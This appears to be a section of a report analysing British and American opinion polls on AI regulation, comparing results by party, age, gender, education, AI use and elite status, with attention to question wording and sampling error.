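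Other sponsors have reported similar majorities for strengthening Britain's AI Security Institute, which now depends on voluntary cooperation. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, which campaigns for such measures, found that 74% would make the institute a regulator and 71% supported licensing. The research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults for *UK Compass* in December 2025. A companion page, *UK AI Compass*, reports that 78% wanted the institute, or a body like it, to have real powers to make AI safe. YouGov collected the answers for both polls, so a fault in its panel could have skewed both results.

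The British also share Americans' doubts about whether the government can regulate AI. In *UK Compass*, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI and 78% wanted a public body to have real powers, so at least 58% held both views (78 + 80 − 100). One focus group participant, a policy researcher called Chioma, said that only government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

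British answers on safety and speed depend heavily on the question. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. But in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), 43% wanted AI to move responsibly at the expense of speed, and 39% wanted it to move fast to stay at the frontier. ITIF is an American think tank that often opposes strict technology rules.

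The results of the two polls probably differ less than they appear to. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 38% also agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries even if this meant lighter rules, almost the same share as chose speed in 2024. At least 27% must have agreed with both statements (89 + 38 − 100). The majority for safety will be smaller in a poll where those people have to choose between the two.

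British support for stopping the most advanced systems is also close to American levels. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025). ControlAI reported 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. People who would accept slow development could agree with that, so the 60% figure better measures support for a ban.

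In Britain, 72% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% when the question was asked before the release of ChatGPT, according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The later survey had 3,513 respondents, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise. More than 75% of them wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reported. People who want to use AI can also want oversight. Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* argues for faster adoption and also links comfort with AI to safeguards such as human oversight.

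YouGov polled Britons again in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI risk, and headlined the results *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Soon afterwards, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five were not fans of the big AI companies. Dislike of the companies may well increase support for regulating them, but it isn't a measure of that support.

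Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), based on a survey of 32 countries, describes Britons as fairly cautious about AI and people in other parts of the world as more enthusiastic. British results may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Polls in Asia and the EU have rarely asked about regulators' powers, liability or pauses, so the German, Indian and Chinese answers to Lundgren and Tallberg are the closest substitute.

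### American parties disagree about the government more than about AI

Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to rate AI a high risk to society. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 to rate that risk on a five-point scale, and 49% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 50% of independents chose one of the top two ratings.

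The partisan gap is larger when a question mentions the government. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said it had done too much. Most of the other Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, as one would expect from people whose party held the White House.

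Other party gaps also vary with the question. They were five or six points on questions about a guaranteed off switch and a new federal agency, but 22 points when the Associated Press and NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast.

The gaps on specific policies may be small because people haven't learned which side their party is on. Party leaders have given voters cues on abortion and guns for decades. On AI, by contrast, a Republican and a Democratic senator wrote the AI LEAD Act together, and candidates from both parties turned against data centres in 2026. Voters on both sides also share several worries about AI, such as lost jobs and danger to children.

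There is little evidence so far that Democrats and Republicans are moving apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its question about regulation twice, and the gap between the parties was 24 points in late winter and 22 in summer. Over the same months, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, which narrowed that gap slightly too. The margin of error on a change in the gap is up to about ±10 points, so these surveys could have missed a modest shift in either direction.

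The surveys also ended in July. In September, Trump resisted calls for a slowdown while Sanders and Casar proposed a pause, which gave voters clearer cues than before. If Republican voters follow the president, the gap could grow quickly. Repeating the same questions in 2027 would show whether it has.

### Age, gender, education and use of AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey shows how weakly feelings about AI predict views on regulation.

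| Group of American adults | Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 74% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 64% | 60% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 70% | 57% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 71% | 64% |
| Used it once or a few times | 40% | 70% | 60% |
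| Used it many times or almost daily | 29% | 63% | 60% |

People who hadn't used AI were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to have a negative effect, but only 8 points more likely to say the government had done too little. The 8-point gap could be due to chance, given the size of the groups. Even among the heaviest users, more than six in ten wanted the government to do more.

Familiarity with AI made more difference to who people thought should regulate it. In late winter, 57% of heavy users and 38% of non-users wanted the federal government to take the lead. Most of the gap arose because more non-users were unsure (42%, compared with 28% of heavy users); only a fifth of non-users preferred the states.

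Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older Americans. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 gave AI one of the top two risk ratings, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The pattern seems to be reversed in Britain, where *UK Compass* found that 63% of people aged 18 to 24 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 78% of those aged 55 and over. The questions differ, so the comparison needs some caution, but a campaign that works on young Americans might need to target a different audience in Britain.

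Age has no clear effect on Americans' demand for regulation. The youngest and oldest groups were the most likely to say the government had done too little, and people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely. The ten-point difference between the youngest group and those aged 30 to 49 is barely larger than chance could explain.

Women are somewhat more worried about AI than men in both the United States and Britain. In the American survey by Eom and colleagues, 51% of women and 45% of men gave AI one of the top two risk ratings. In Britain, women were ten percentage points more likely than men to be concerned, and 13% of women were excited, compared with 25% of men. But across the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, women and men were about equally likely to agree that AI requires regulation, after the researchers accounted for other differences.

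Americans with degrees see more benefit from AI but no less risk. Among graduates, 28% gave AI one of the top two ratings for benefit to society, compared with 21% of people with no education beyond high school. In each group, 48% gave it one of the top two ratings for risk. Eom and colleagues didn't ask about specific rules, but in the seven-country survey, which covered regulation in general, more educated people supported it more strongly.

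In Britain, *UK Compass* found that people from ethnic minorities were much more likely than white people to have used AI tools (80% against 57%) and to trust the government on AI (31% against 16%). They were only slightly less likely to want strong regulation (79% against 86%).

### Perceived risk, ideology and elites

People's views of AI predict a preference for safety better than these characteristics do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity favoured safety much more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Respondents' position on the left–right scale made almost no difference.

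This doesn't prove that fear of AI causes people to want safety rules. The researchers randomly assigned the proposals but not people's level of fear. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic and the least interested in putting safety first, so part of the link may reflect differences between countries. If perceived risk drives the preference, a serious accident could increase support for safety rules, and several years without one could weaken it.

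The result on ideology is compatible with the American party gap because party loyalty is different from ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and who should provide for people. A voter can defend a president's record on AI without having firm views on public ownership.

Support for AI regulation was also broadly similar across the political spectrum in Britain, according to the National Centre for Social Research's British Social Attitudes report on AI (2025). People were more divided over particular uses. For example, those with authoritarian views were more positive about facial recognition in policing than those with libertarian views (see the full chapter). People who agree that AI needs rules can therefore disagree about which uses to restrict.

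Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 elites (people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job) with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups didn't differ significantly on international rules.

Nationality may also explain some of that gap. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but about 13% each in Britain, Germany and the United States. An elite group with many Indian and Chinese members would show a weaker preference for safety even if status made no difference within any country. The Chinese members would also strengthen the group's preference for government.

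If the gap holds within countries, it matters for legislation, because most legislators and senior officials have degrees, good incomes and professional jobs. They might readily create a regulator but give it more room to promote innovation than the public would like. Comparing elites with other people separately in each country would be a simple way to test whether the gap holds.
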